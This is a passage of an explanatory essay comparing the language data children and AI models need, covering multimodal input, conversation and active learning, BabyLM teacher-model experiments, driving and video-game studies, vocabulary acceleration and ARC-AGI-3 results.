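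Zhuang and colleagues' results put an upper limit on the exchange rate for their small models. On the two tests where pictures helped, the text-only models had caught up by 50 million tokens, which is 500 times the smallest dataset. So even for the smallest dataset, the rate can't have been above 500, unless the models with pictures got worse with more data. It was probably much lower, and by 50 million tokens it had fallen to one or less.

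| Learners | Ability | Words needed without sight, for each word needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers born blind | Early vocabulary | About 1.3 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' models, smallest dataset | Two tests of word meaning | At most 500 |
| The same models, largest dataset | The same tests | 1 or less |
| Wu and colleagues' models, October study | Predicting ordinary text | About 1 |

The estimates for the models depend on how well the networks use pictures, and a child may learn much more from seeing something than a network does from a picture. The figure for toddlers avoids this problem, but a blind toddler still hears, touches and moves, while a text-only model does not. The exchange rate for all the senses together could be much higher. Byrnes doubts that missing senses matter so much, because people who are both deaf and blind are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks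 that depend on those senses. But they still have touch, as Helen Keller did.

The data gap between models and children that missing senses might explain is smallest for grammar. Text-only BabyLM models handle common constructions well after 100 million words, perhaps only four times what a child needs. Small models fail on rarer constructions, but no experiment has shown that pictures would help with those.

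Knowledge of the world accounts for more of the gap, but people also get much of that knowledge by reading. A law student learns contract law from text, as a model does, and needs only a tiny fraction of the words. A defender of the compensation argument can fairly reply that she had already learned about promises and ownership by living among people. But that makes it even harder to measure how much text can replace a given amount of experience, because her childhood experience would then help with everything she reads later.

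The size of the whole training set also overstates how much text a model needs to learn any one thing. If "zebra" occurs once in every million words, it appears more than 22 million times in 30 trillion tokens of training text, and a model surely doesn't need all of those mentions to learn that zebras have stripes. To measure how much extra text makes up for never seeing a zebra, we would have to compare the number of mentions a model needs to learn what a zebra looks like with the number a child needs, and nobody has published that count.

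## Conversation and action: input that children help to produce

Much of what a child hears is a response to her, but the experiments described so far treat her input as something one could record and play to any learner. When she points at a dog, her father says "Yes, a dog!" He keeps his sentences short because she is two. If she says "doggy eat", he may answer "He's eating his dinner, isn't he?", which gives her the full form of what she was trying to say. A language model in pretraining gets the same text whatever it has learned so far.

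If children learn more easily from words that fit the moment, a word count understates what they get from the talk they hear. In Vong and colleagues' head-camera study, a model learned at least as much from one correct label as from seven mentions in ordinary talk, and an adult who names what a child is looking at gives her something close to a label. But a factor of seven is small next to the 670,000-fold data gap between an average five-year-old and a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, so well-timed and well-chosen words would have to help far more than that to explain the gap.

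### A guessing game

In principle they can. Suppose a player has to find a secret whole number between 1 and 1,000, and learns from each hint whether the number is above some cut-off. If she chooses the cut-offs, she can start with 500 and halve the number of candidates with each answer. Ten questions are always enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

If a machine picks the cut-offs at random, most hints soon become useless. Once the player knows that the number is between 400 and 420, she learns nothing from hearing that it is above 73. To settle on 412, she needs to hear both that the number is above 411 and that it is not above 412. With 999 possible cut-offs, she waits on average about 500 hints for one of these hints and another 999 for the other. A helper who knows the number could give her both at once.

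| Who chooses the hints | Hints to get down to about ten candidates | Hints to find the number |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | About 200 | About 1,500 |
| The player | 7 | 10 |
| A helper who knows the answer | 2 | 2 |

After *n* questions, the player has about 1,000/2ⁿ candidates left, while *n* random hints leave about 2,000/*n*. Halving what remains takes one more question or twice as many hints, so the advantage of asking questions grows with the size of the problem. Finding a number between 1 and a million takes 20 questions or 1.5 million random hints, a ratio of 75,000. For this reason Gwern, though sceptical, grants in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that a learner's choice of data could in theory account for the entire gap.

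Machine learning researchers call the player's method active learning. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes the usual version, in which a program trains on a few labelled examples, searches a large unlabelled collection for the ones it is least certain about, has a person label them, and trains again. The BabyLM challenge has had one winner that worked roughly this way, the 2025 Strict-Small model, which concentrated on the words it predicted least well and beat GPT-BERT by one point.

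The game makes the method look better than it is, because the player knows all the possible answers and can ask about any of them. A two-year-old can find out what is in a cupboard by opening it, but she can't ask to hear more relative clauses. Random hints are also a poor stand-in for a model's training text, most of which people wrote to tell other people something.

### Live speakers and recordings

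Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, compared what babies learn from a person with what they learn from a recording of the same person. The babies were nine-month-olds from English-speaking American homes. At that age, babies are losing the ability to distinguish speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. Over four weeks, one group had twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read picture books, played with toys, made eye contact and used the babies' names. A control group had similar sessions in English. In the test, a repeating Mandarin syllable sometimes changed to a very similar one. The babies had learned that if they turned their heads at a change, they would see a toy bear bang a drum or a toy monkey clash its cymbals.

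The ten babies who completed the Mandarin sessions and the test scored 65.7 per cent, and the eleven in the control group scored 56.7, where guessing would give 50. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives, after hearing only 33,120 syllables of it on average. If a Mandarin word has about a syllable and a half, that is about 22,000 words, slightly more than an average child hears in a day.

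Two more groups got the same speakers and materials on DVD, one with pictures and the other with sound only. These babies heard 50 per cent more syllables than the live group but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

These babies clearly learned less from recorded speech than from live speech. The reason may be attention, which observers rated on a five-point scale. The babies averaged 3.5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with sound alone. If a live speaker helps mainly by keeping a baby interested, the result has little bearing on the data gap, because a network processes every word it gets, interesting or not. Raviv and colleagues' models learned words from synthetic speech alone. The experiment with babies also tested only one pair of speech sounds, and it doesn't separate the effect of a speaker who responds from that of one who is merely in the room.

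Later experiments used video chat to separate the two. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes one that tested whether children aged 24 to 30 months could learn made-up verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. Some children saw an experimenter in person, some talked with her over video chat, and some watched a recording of her chat with another child. Children learned the verbs in person and over video chat but not from the recording, so a responsive partner seems to help even through a screen. But Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, tested 176 toddlers of about the same age and found that a responsive speaker on a screen was not enough for them to learn a new word.

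Older children depend less on such help. The preschoolers in *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* did equally well with a live reader, a reader on video chat and a recorded reader who only seemed to respond. Children also come to depend less on the slow, high-pitched, exaggerated speech that many adults use with babies. In *Look Who's Talking NOW!*, 21-month-olds as a group learned new words only from such speech, but those with larger vocabularies could also learn from ordinary speech, as could 27-month-olds.

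### How much turn-taking is worth

Outside the laboratory, researchers count conversational turns, in which a child and an adult answer each other. *Shaping linguistic input in parent‐infant interactions* cites a meta-analysis in which children's later language was more closely related to the number of turns than to the number of words adults said to them. In the classroom recordings of *A year in words*, the children who took the most turns gained vocabulary fastest, after allowing for their age, their sex and how much the adults and other children talked. Among the preterm children in *A Comparative Analysis of Language Skills and Parent–Child Interactions*, the number of turns at 16 months correlated at 0.66 with vocabulary at 24 months.

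However, talkative children get more replies, so children's language must also affect how much conversation they get. *Mother–infant social and language interactions at 3 months* cites a study of children between 9 and 24 months in which conversational turns and language skills each affected the other. *Pause and utterance duration in child-directed speech* found that parents were slower to answer children with small vocabularies, which could be a cause or a result of the small vocabularies.

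Trials that change what parents do give better evidence. Naja Ferjan Ramírez, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues randomly chose which families to coach while their babies were between 6 and 18 months old. The coaches encouraged parents to use the exaggerated style and take turns with their babies. In 2020 the team reported that children in the coached families said about 100 words at 18 months, compared with about 60 in the other families. Children whose families increased turn-taking more also had larger vocabularies up to the age of 30 months.

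A typical child goes from 60 words to 100 in a month or two. If the coaching caused the whole difference, it reduced the speech these children needed by 18 months by perhaps a tenth. The true reduction may be smaller, because parents counted the words themselves and knew whether they had been coached. But the uncoached parents also talked with their babies, so the trial measures the effect of somewhat more conversation rather than the effect of conversation as a whole.

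Studies of communities where adults rarely address babies come closer to testing that. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson recorded ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico and reported in 2020 that people spoke directly to them for less than four minutes an hour. By the rough measures available, the children babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at the usual ages. Frequent talk tailored to the child therefore can't be a requirement for learning a language, though these children could still overhear a great deal and may have learned to get more out of it. How children adapt to what different cultures offer them is one of the new questions Rowland and colleagues list for their field.

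A child can learn to understand language without speaking. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak but understood complicated English sentences. People could still respond to the boy's looks and movements, so he could influence what they said to him, whereas a model in pretraining has no influence on the text it reads.

### Children as explorers

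Rowland and colleagues' constructivist framework, first published in 2025, explains children's fast language learning partly by their own activity. Its keywords are active learning, dynamic development, a language-ready brain and a multimodal environment, meaning one that reaches several senses. Dynamic development matters because a child's growing skills keep changing her input. A baby who can crawl reaches new toys, and one who can point gets people to name things. Gert Westermann, a co-author, says in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children learn language with such apparent ease because they take an active role in a rich social and physical world. The framework is a guide for building theories, so other studies would have to measure how much this activity reduces the number of words a child needs.

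The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has made the best-known case that childhood is a time for exploring. She argued that any learner has to divide its time between trying new things and using what already works. Adults mostly have to use what already works, but children can explore because others feed and protect them. Her later work *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) sets out the limits of today's AI through three stories about a golem, a digital child and a pot of stone soup.

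Some evidence suggests that babies explore sensibly. A 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a study in which Rebecca Saxe's group showed 144 babies cartoon animals, repeating some and occasionally adding a new one. The babies looked longer at the new animals than at the familiar ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of rational exploration.

Gwern doubts that children choose their input well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a game or a computer they seem to press things almost at random, whereas an adult would learn faster by thinking first. The repetition is weaker evidence of poor choices than it looks, because networks also gain from repetition. The model that Raviv and colleagues trained on one child's speech needed about 25 passes over it to learn words well. A toddler who understood a tenth of a video the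 first time may have good reason to watch it again.

Wide exploration, like the random pressing, is slow when the answer is ordinary but helps when it is unusual. Gopnik, Christopher Lucas and colleagues showed this in 2014 with a machine that lit up only when two particular blocks were on it together. Four- and five-year-olds were better than adults at working this out, because the adults tended to assume that a single block was enough. This is evidence that children learn flexibly about causes, but it falls well short of showing that this helps them learn a language from fewer words.

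### Speech to children as training text

The simplified speech that adults use with children might also be good training text for a model. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small network called BabyBERTa on 5 million words of it. On Zorro, the minimal pairs with simple vocabulary, BabyBERTa matched a model trained on 30 billion words, 6,000 times as many.

In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on either speech to children or the same amount of Wikipedia text. They did this in three languages, using 2.3 to 4.3 million words of each kind of text. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

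| Test | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro (English) | 76 | 69 |
| Subject-verb agreement, English | 60 | 71 |
| Subject-verb agreement, French | 64 | 80 |
| Subject-verb agreement, German | 69 | 81 |

The better score on Zorro comes partly from questions, which make up 40 per cent of the English speech to children. Differences in vocabulary can also distort such comparisons. For example, "daddy" occurs 7,028 times in that speech and five times in the Wikipedia sample. The team therefore wrote new agreement tests using only words that occur in both, including rare and common ones. Speech to children still gave no advantage. Padovani and colleagues also cite an experiment with models that learn from sound, in which speech to children may have helped early on but speech to adults eventually led to better generalisation. They add that evidence for a benefit to children themselves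 is scarce and limited to narrow areas such as intonation.

These experiments found that simple, repetitive speech is mostly not good material for learning grammar, but they can't test whether responding to the learner helps. Although a mother's words suited her own child at that moment, in a transcript they can't adapt to the model being trained on them.

### Models with a teacher

The BabyLM organisers added an interaction track in 2025 to test responsiveness. Entrants could train a student model with help from a larger teacher model, which could mark or correct the student's writing or produce new text for it. The student could be trained on at most 100 million words, including the teacher's but not counting repeats, and could generate at most 100 million. It could not have access to the teacher's internal probabilities.

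In the organisers' own version, the student continued a passage and the teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trained on the corrected text and was trained to favour the teacher's wording over its own. This resembles the father's reply to "doggy eat", but the teacher had been trained on some 15 trillion tokens, far more text than a father has read.

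Four teams submitted ten models. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes the winner, a GPT-2 model that learned to tell stories. It always got the same fairy-tale opening, and the teacher gave each story up to three points for readability, coherence and creativity. Training then made high-scoring stories more probable. Charpentier and colleagues report scores that allow a comparison with ordinary training.

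| Model | Training | Language ability | Resemblance to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2 | Organisers' corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| GPT-2 | Storytelling (winner) | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-BERT, best version for language ability | Standard | 63.0 | 18.5 |

With the same design, students with a teacher were slightly worse at language and slightly more like people. Changing the design made a much larger difference than adding a teacher. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. The organisers closed the track for 2026 because it had few entries and none had beaten the Strict models. Choshen and colleagues still let entrants use a teacher in the main tracks, where the words a student writes now count towards the total it may process.

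Mayer Martins and colleagues report a much more impressive figure for storytelling itself. A student that had read 90 million words, counting repeats, then practised telling stories, using a further million words of input. The teacher marked its stories higher than those of a model that had read 500 million words and never practised. On this measure, a million words of interaction had as much effect as 410 million words of reading. But the practised student had been trained to earn these marks, plus a bonus for length, and the other model had not. Practice left most of the other test scores unchanged, though accuracy at keeping track of objects rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. The practice also required 331,200 stories, more than a child could tell in a lifetime.

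A teacher does seem to speed up word learning. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) alternated three steps of ordinary training with one interactive step. In the interactive step, the student model tried to complete a sentence from its first five tokens, and a fully trained model of the same design showed it another completion. A separate program estimated how much training a model would normally need to write each completion, and the reward was higher when the writing was advanced for the amount of training the student had had. The table shows how many training steps the student took to learn common words from the BabyLM text. The first column of figures gives the steps needed to get halfway from its worst predictions to its best, and the second gives the average across this and stricter standards.

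| Training | Steps to halfway | Steps, averaged over standards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 870 | 1,510 |
| With the student's own attempts | 790 | 1,580 |
| With the teacher's versions | 400 | 1,410 |
| With both | 130 | 890 |

Attempts alone made little difference, but attempts paired with a teacher's version cut the number of training steps by a factor of seven at the easier standard and 1.7 on average. The students also learned best the words they had used most in their attempts. However, the teacher had trained for ten times as many steps as the students, and its sentences passed on some of that training. The method also saved only training steps, on words that a model would soon have learned anyway.

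Grammar has been harder to improve. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and adults. It scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, against 72 for a standard model, but it was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one, scoring 64 per cent against 58. Further training on pairs of real and random replies raised this to 68. Four other kinds of reward, including scores from a larger model, did not help with replies, and nothing the team tried improved grammar much.

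They describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, a model had to summarise a passage well enough for a second model to answer a question about it. In the other, a model was rewarded for producing sentences unlikely to make a parent ask what the child meant. The second experiment made the model's own sentences more grammatical but had little or no effect on its minimal pair scores.

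### Bodies, robots and rewards

A child's actions also affect things, and some researchers think that this comes before language. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) asks what words could refer to for an agent that can't explore its world. It describes robots that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built in the 2000s, which ignored what was familiar and explored what was new. Those robots did not learn language, but Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) have since combined curiosity with language learning in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*. Their simulated robots learned to carry out commands such as "push red cube", and learned faster when curiosity guided their exploration. Such commands are a tiny part of a language, and a robot needs to act to learn them. Nobody has shown that a robot's experience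 reduces how much text a model needs for anything else, which is Gwern's objection to embodiment.

Today's leading models learn from the results of their actions during reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and gets a score, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model's actions therefore affect what it learns from next, as a child's do. A model that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again is also exploring in a modest way.

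But the developers usually choose the tasks, so the model has much less freedom than a child to decide what to learn. The reward also often contains little information. Mayer Martins and colleagues' student model received the sum of three marks, which had ten possible values and so carried at most 3.3 bits. An English word usually carries more than that, at one bit per letter. A toddler who says something odd gets a whole sentence in reply, along with a puzzled look.

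Children also start interacting earlier in their learning than models do. Reinforcement learning works on a model that has already been trained on a lot of text, and the storytelling student trained on only 20 million words scored close to zero however long the reinforcement learning continued. Babies take turns with their mothers at four to six months, before they can say a word, and those who take more turns at that age tend to have larger vocabularies at two.

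## Learning one more thing: drivers, game players and new words

A more direct way to deal with the head start is to take a person and a model that have both already learned a great deal and compare how much data each needs to learn one more skill. Earlier experience should then matter less, but the result still depends on how much of that experience helps with the new skill. Two essays from June 2026 disagree about how much it helps.

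In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that even if pretraining only gives models what evolution gave humans, that wouldn't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each further skill. An educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, yet the companies that supply AI developers with training data hire hundreds of experts for each skill, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had already argued that building in skills this way would make little sense if a human-like learner were close.

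The hiring shows what developers pay for, which may be more than a model needs. A company that can afford 300 experts has little reason to test whether 30 would be enough. Patel cites no experiment that measures the minimum a model needs.

Knoche argues that most of the gap arises because the usual comparisons set an experienced person against an untrained network. He mentions AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then played the equivalent of 13,300 years against versions of itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year, but starts out already knowing what an army is and how to use a mouse.

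### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Knoche replies to this kind of comparison that people are "fine-tuned on driving" after roughly two decades of pretraining. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task.) Patel allows for the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, but says that Waymo and Tesla have still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

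He doesn't give his calculation, but a published dataset allows a partial check. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. That is 22,000 times the teenager's 20 hours. But by 16 she has been awake for about 80,000 hours, and the dataset is less than six times that.

The 447,000 hours leave out part of what a Waymo car needs. The models in the study received the positions of nearby cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, which other systems had already detected. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Patel's figure is easier to reach with Tesla, whose customers have supervised its system for 10 billion miles of driving. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 4,000 times the teenager's waking life. But nobody outside Tesla knows how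 many of those miles the system learned from. Depending on the count, the teenager needs less data by a factor of six, several thousand or many thousands more.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with everything Waymo has collected is unfair. In the comparison he considers fair, any general-purpose learning algorithm now known would first spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. It would then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

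Knoche answers that the resulting model might be too big for a car's computer, so its absence from the roads proves little. Byrnes had anticipated this objection and rejects it. Knoche also gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If he means two years around the clock, that is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times what Byrnes allows for practice but less than a quarter of the teenager's waking life. Such a system would need less total experience than a person but far more driving, so it wouldn't meet Byrnes's challenge. Knoche accepts that a few algorithmic ideas are missing.

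In Knoche's essay, the closest example to Byrnes's test is Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned to play Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It learned to predict what would happen next in the game, then practised inside those predictions. It learned most of what it needed about the effects of a player's actions even when only 100 of those hours included a record of key presses and mouse movements. That resembles a long period of watching followed by a little practice. But all the video showed the game it was going to play, whereas a teenager learning to drive has spent most of her life doing other things.

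### Games with the clues removed

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should slow down when that knowledge stops being useful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this with a simple computer game. The player must fetch a key and carry it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They changed how the game looked or responded while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same, and recruited a new group of 120 people for each version.

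| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space patterned like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Patterned space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
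| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so in the version with plain blocks.

In the version with all the visual clues hidden, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

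To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a program on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The program started without knowledge of the world and got an extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what one could climb made no significant difference. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear.

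On the smaller game, the program needed about 4 million actions, while people needed 3,000 with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. At the same pace of about 3,000 actions a minute, 20 minutes on the full game would be 60,000 actions. So even after losing most of the visual clues, people apparently needed far fewer actions on a harder game than the program did on an easier one. Hiding the clues made people 11 times slower, which leaves much of the difference unexplained. But people still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, and they expected a game to have a goal. The designers tried a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

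Algorithms have improved since 2018, too. Knoche describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns how a game works and uses that knowledge to plan its moves. Starting from nothing, it outscored the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. It did terribly in some of the others, scoring 100 points in the detective game Private Eye against a human score of around 70,000. Its worst games are mostly ones with rare rewards, where a player has to guess where to look. Dubey's players relied most on what they already knew when making such guesses.

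Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours. Systems of this kind also learn from imagined play and from replaying old experience, and he thinks a comparison with people should include this. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, played about 40 million games against itself. If a later system needed only 100 real games and imagined the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would still want to know about the imagined ones. People can imagine games too, but they take in little else while doing so.

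Dubey and colleagues' experiment shows that adults depend on prior knowledge, but not where they got it. People clearly learn that keys open doors. It's less clear whether they learn the idea of an object, because babies of two months already expect objects to move as connected wholes. Babies begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge that appears earliest also mattered most in their game. Evolution may have supplied the most useful ideas, or babies may learn them first because they are useful everywhere. Even a two-month-old has had hundreds of waking hours in which to learn. Every player had both a human brain and a childhood, so an experiment with adults can't separate the effects of evolution from those of learning.

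Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Whether the next word costs less

Vocabulary lets us follow the change within a single learner. If knowing more makes learning easier, a child should need less exposure to learn her five-hundredth word than her fifth. Frank tested this in his August 2026 study of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had completed at least three checklists over a period of months, marking which words the child said.

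Frank's model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears the word. He asked whether the drops stay the same size. In simplified form, his equation is

log-odds of saying a word = child's learning ability + κ × log(age) − difficulty of the word

where the odds are the chance that a child says the word divided by the chance that she doesn't. Since children hear words at a roughly constant rate at these ages, age stands in for the amount of language heard. If κ is 1, the odds rise in proportion to the input. If it is larger, each new hour of speech adds more than the one before.

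Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 9 per cent chance of saying a certain word at 18 months, and has heard a third more speech by 24 months. Her chance would rise to 12 per cent if κ were 1, but to 73 per cent if κ were 11.5, his estimate for the largest American group. When Frank fixed κ at 1, the equation had children learning the words on the checklist at ages ranging from five months to 21 years.

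He then trained 180 small GPT-2 models on between half a million and 24 million words of talk with children. He measured how much probability they gave to 609 words from the checklist and fitted a curve to each word's improvement. The slopes clustered around 1. The models' average error followed a scaling law in which every doubling of the text, whether from 1 to 2 million words or from 10 to 20 million, removed about 20 per cent of the error that more text could remove. Frank calls this a constant proportional return. By his measure, the children's proportional return rose with age.

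Frank suggests this acceleration as a possible explanation for the data gap. A learner who learns more from each million words than from the last would soon pull ahead of one who learns the same amount from each. He also estimated how often children had heard each word before saying it. The number fell steeply with age, from thousands of times for a toddler saying "book" to perhaps a handful for a preschooler saying "ibex".

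### Maturation and the checklist

A child's brain also matures between her first and third birthdays, and Frank's equation can't separate the effect of this from what she gains by knowing more words. Both happen as she gets older, and he uses age to measure input. If her memory improves because her brain is growing, she will seem to be learning more from the same amount of speech, just as she would if knowing more words were helping her.

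Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, examined one likely contributor, word recognition. They pooled experiments in which 2,555 children saw two pictures and heard a sentence naming one of them, such as "Look at the ball!" Between six months and six years, children became faster and more accurate at looking at the right picture. This should help them learn new words, because a child who quickly recognises "ball" in "Can you put the ball in the crate?" has a better chance of working out what a crate is.

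Children who recognised words faster at the start of a study gained vocabulary faster, but those whose speed improved most didn't show correspondingly greater vocabulary growth. Frank and colleagues found no support for a cycle in which getting faster leads to learning more words, though sparse data could have hidden one. They also can't tell whether speed helps vocabulary, vocabulary helps speed, or general ability helps both.

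Children who start a language late could help separate the effects of age and experience. In the study of deaf children described earlier, those who first encountered American Sign Language between six months and three years were catching up quickly, which suggests that being older helps. But age can't be the only factor, since people with very little early language may have lasting difficulty.

The checklist could also exaggerate the acceleration. Parents either mark a word or leave it blank, so a word that a child has been learning gradually for months appears all at once. If every word needed exactly 1,000 hearings, and every hearing counted equally, children would still go from not saying a word to saying it within a short time, producing a steep curve without any acceleration. The models' scores could improve a little at a time. Frank fitted the same type of curve to both and still found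 slopes of roughly 8 to 10 in two of the American groups, against about 1 for the models, but the curves were fitted to different kinds of measurements.

The falling number of hearings is better evidence of acceleration, because it doesn't depend on how steep the curves are. But the choice of words may affect it, since the checklist consists of words that toddlers commonly say. A rare word is likely to be on the list only if children learn it from few hearings. Frank showed that removing words from the list hardly changes κ, but this doesn't test the effect of rare words that were never on it. Children may also hear rare words in more helpful situations, such as "ibex" at the zoo. So children probably do speed up, but a κ of 11 may overstate how much.

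### Learning that lasts one conversation

Frank's models were also too small, and trained on too little text, to show in-context learning, the fastest kind of learning that language models do. Knoche writes that a large model can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and will follow a project's conventions within a session. In-context learning can fairly be compared to a teenager learning to drive, because the model also draws on everything it has learned before. It also weakens Patel's programming language example, since a model can read a manual too.

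A model keeps what it learns in training for later conversations, but it loses what it learns from a prompt once the text is gone. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi quotes Patel on writing essays with a model. Its first suggestions are bad, and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs it starts to make good ones, but by the end of the session it has lost what it learned about his style. Zvi replies that Patel could save some examples and put them in the prompt each time. That should work for a writing style, which a few pages can illustrate, but much of what an employee learns in a year is harder to write down. A child who repeats "ibex" the day after a visit to the zoo has learned the word quickly and kept it.

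ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) measures how efficiently trained models learn something new within a session. It is a set of small games without words or instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal using only basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that of an object. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. The highest score The Decoder lists is 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

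The scoring squares the ratio of a person's actions to the model's, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level gets 1 per cent for it. The scores therefore don't mean that people finish a hundred times as many games. Not every person solved every game, either. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, about ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them, usually five or more, succeeded.

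Two later models did little better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked.

The evidence had changed by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as people do. The organisers had expected models to need much more exploration, even in games they solved. The comparison covers only the levels Astra completed, so it leaves out cases where Astra failed to work out the rules. But on those levels, a trained model learned something new from about as much experience as a person, without any change to its weights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always need vastly more examples to learn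 one more skill, though it doesn't show that Astra would remember the game the next day.

### Missing algorithms and computing power

Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", and that making current models larger wouldn't put them on it. He thinks the models can still be profitable, even though their training method would be hopeless for educating a person, because developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. He expects the models to struggle in jobs that often involve problems unlike those in their training data, and is willing to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

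Byrnes expects researchers to find a much better algorithm that learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. He guesses that it could reach human-level intelligence on about one consumer gaming processor, including training. A fairer comparison of data would not refute this guess, because he bases it mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does. Knoche contrasts Byrnes with Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the EA Forum. Bouchard also thinks something fundamental is missing, but concludes that human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to supply it.

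Knoche himself expects familiar methods to close most of the remaining gap, but to need more computing power. They include planning with a learned model of the world, replaying old experience and using larger networks. In one experiment he cites, developers had a model write new documents related to those in its training text. This produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original text, but writing the documents took extra computation. He thinks training a human-level system will take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer processor, though the finished system might run on one. If so, governments could still limit the most advanced AI by controlling access to large data centres, whereas if Byrnes is right, they would have to keep track of gaming computers.

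The evidence on data can't settle this, because an algorithm that needs fewer examples may need either more computation or less. But Knoche and Patel agree that AI can transform work without learning as efficiently as people. Knoche writes that even if models stayed 100 times less efficient indefinitely, they could take over jobs quickly, because running another copy of a trained model can cost much less than a salary.

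## Evolution as earlier training: what the genome can carry

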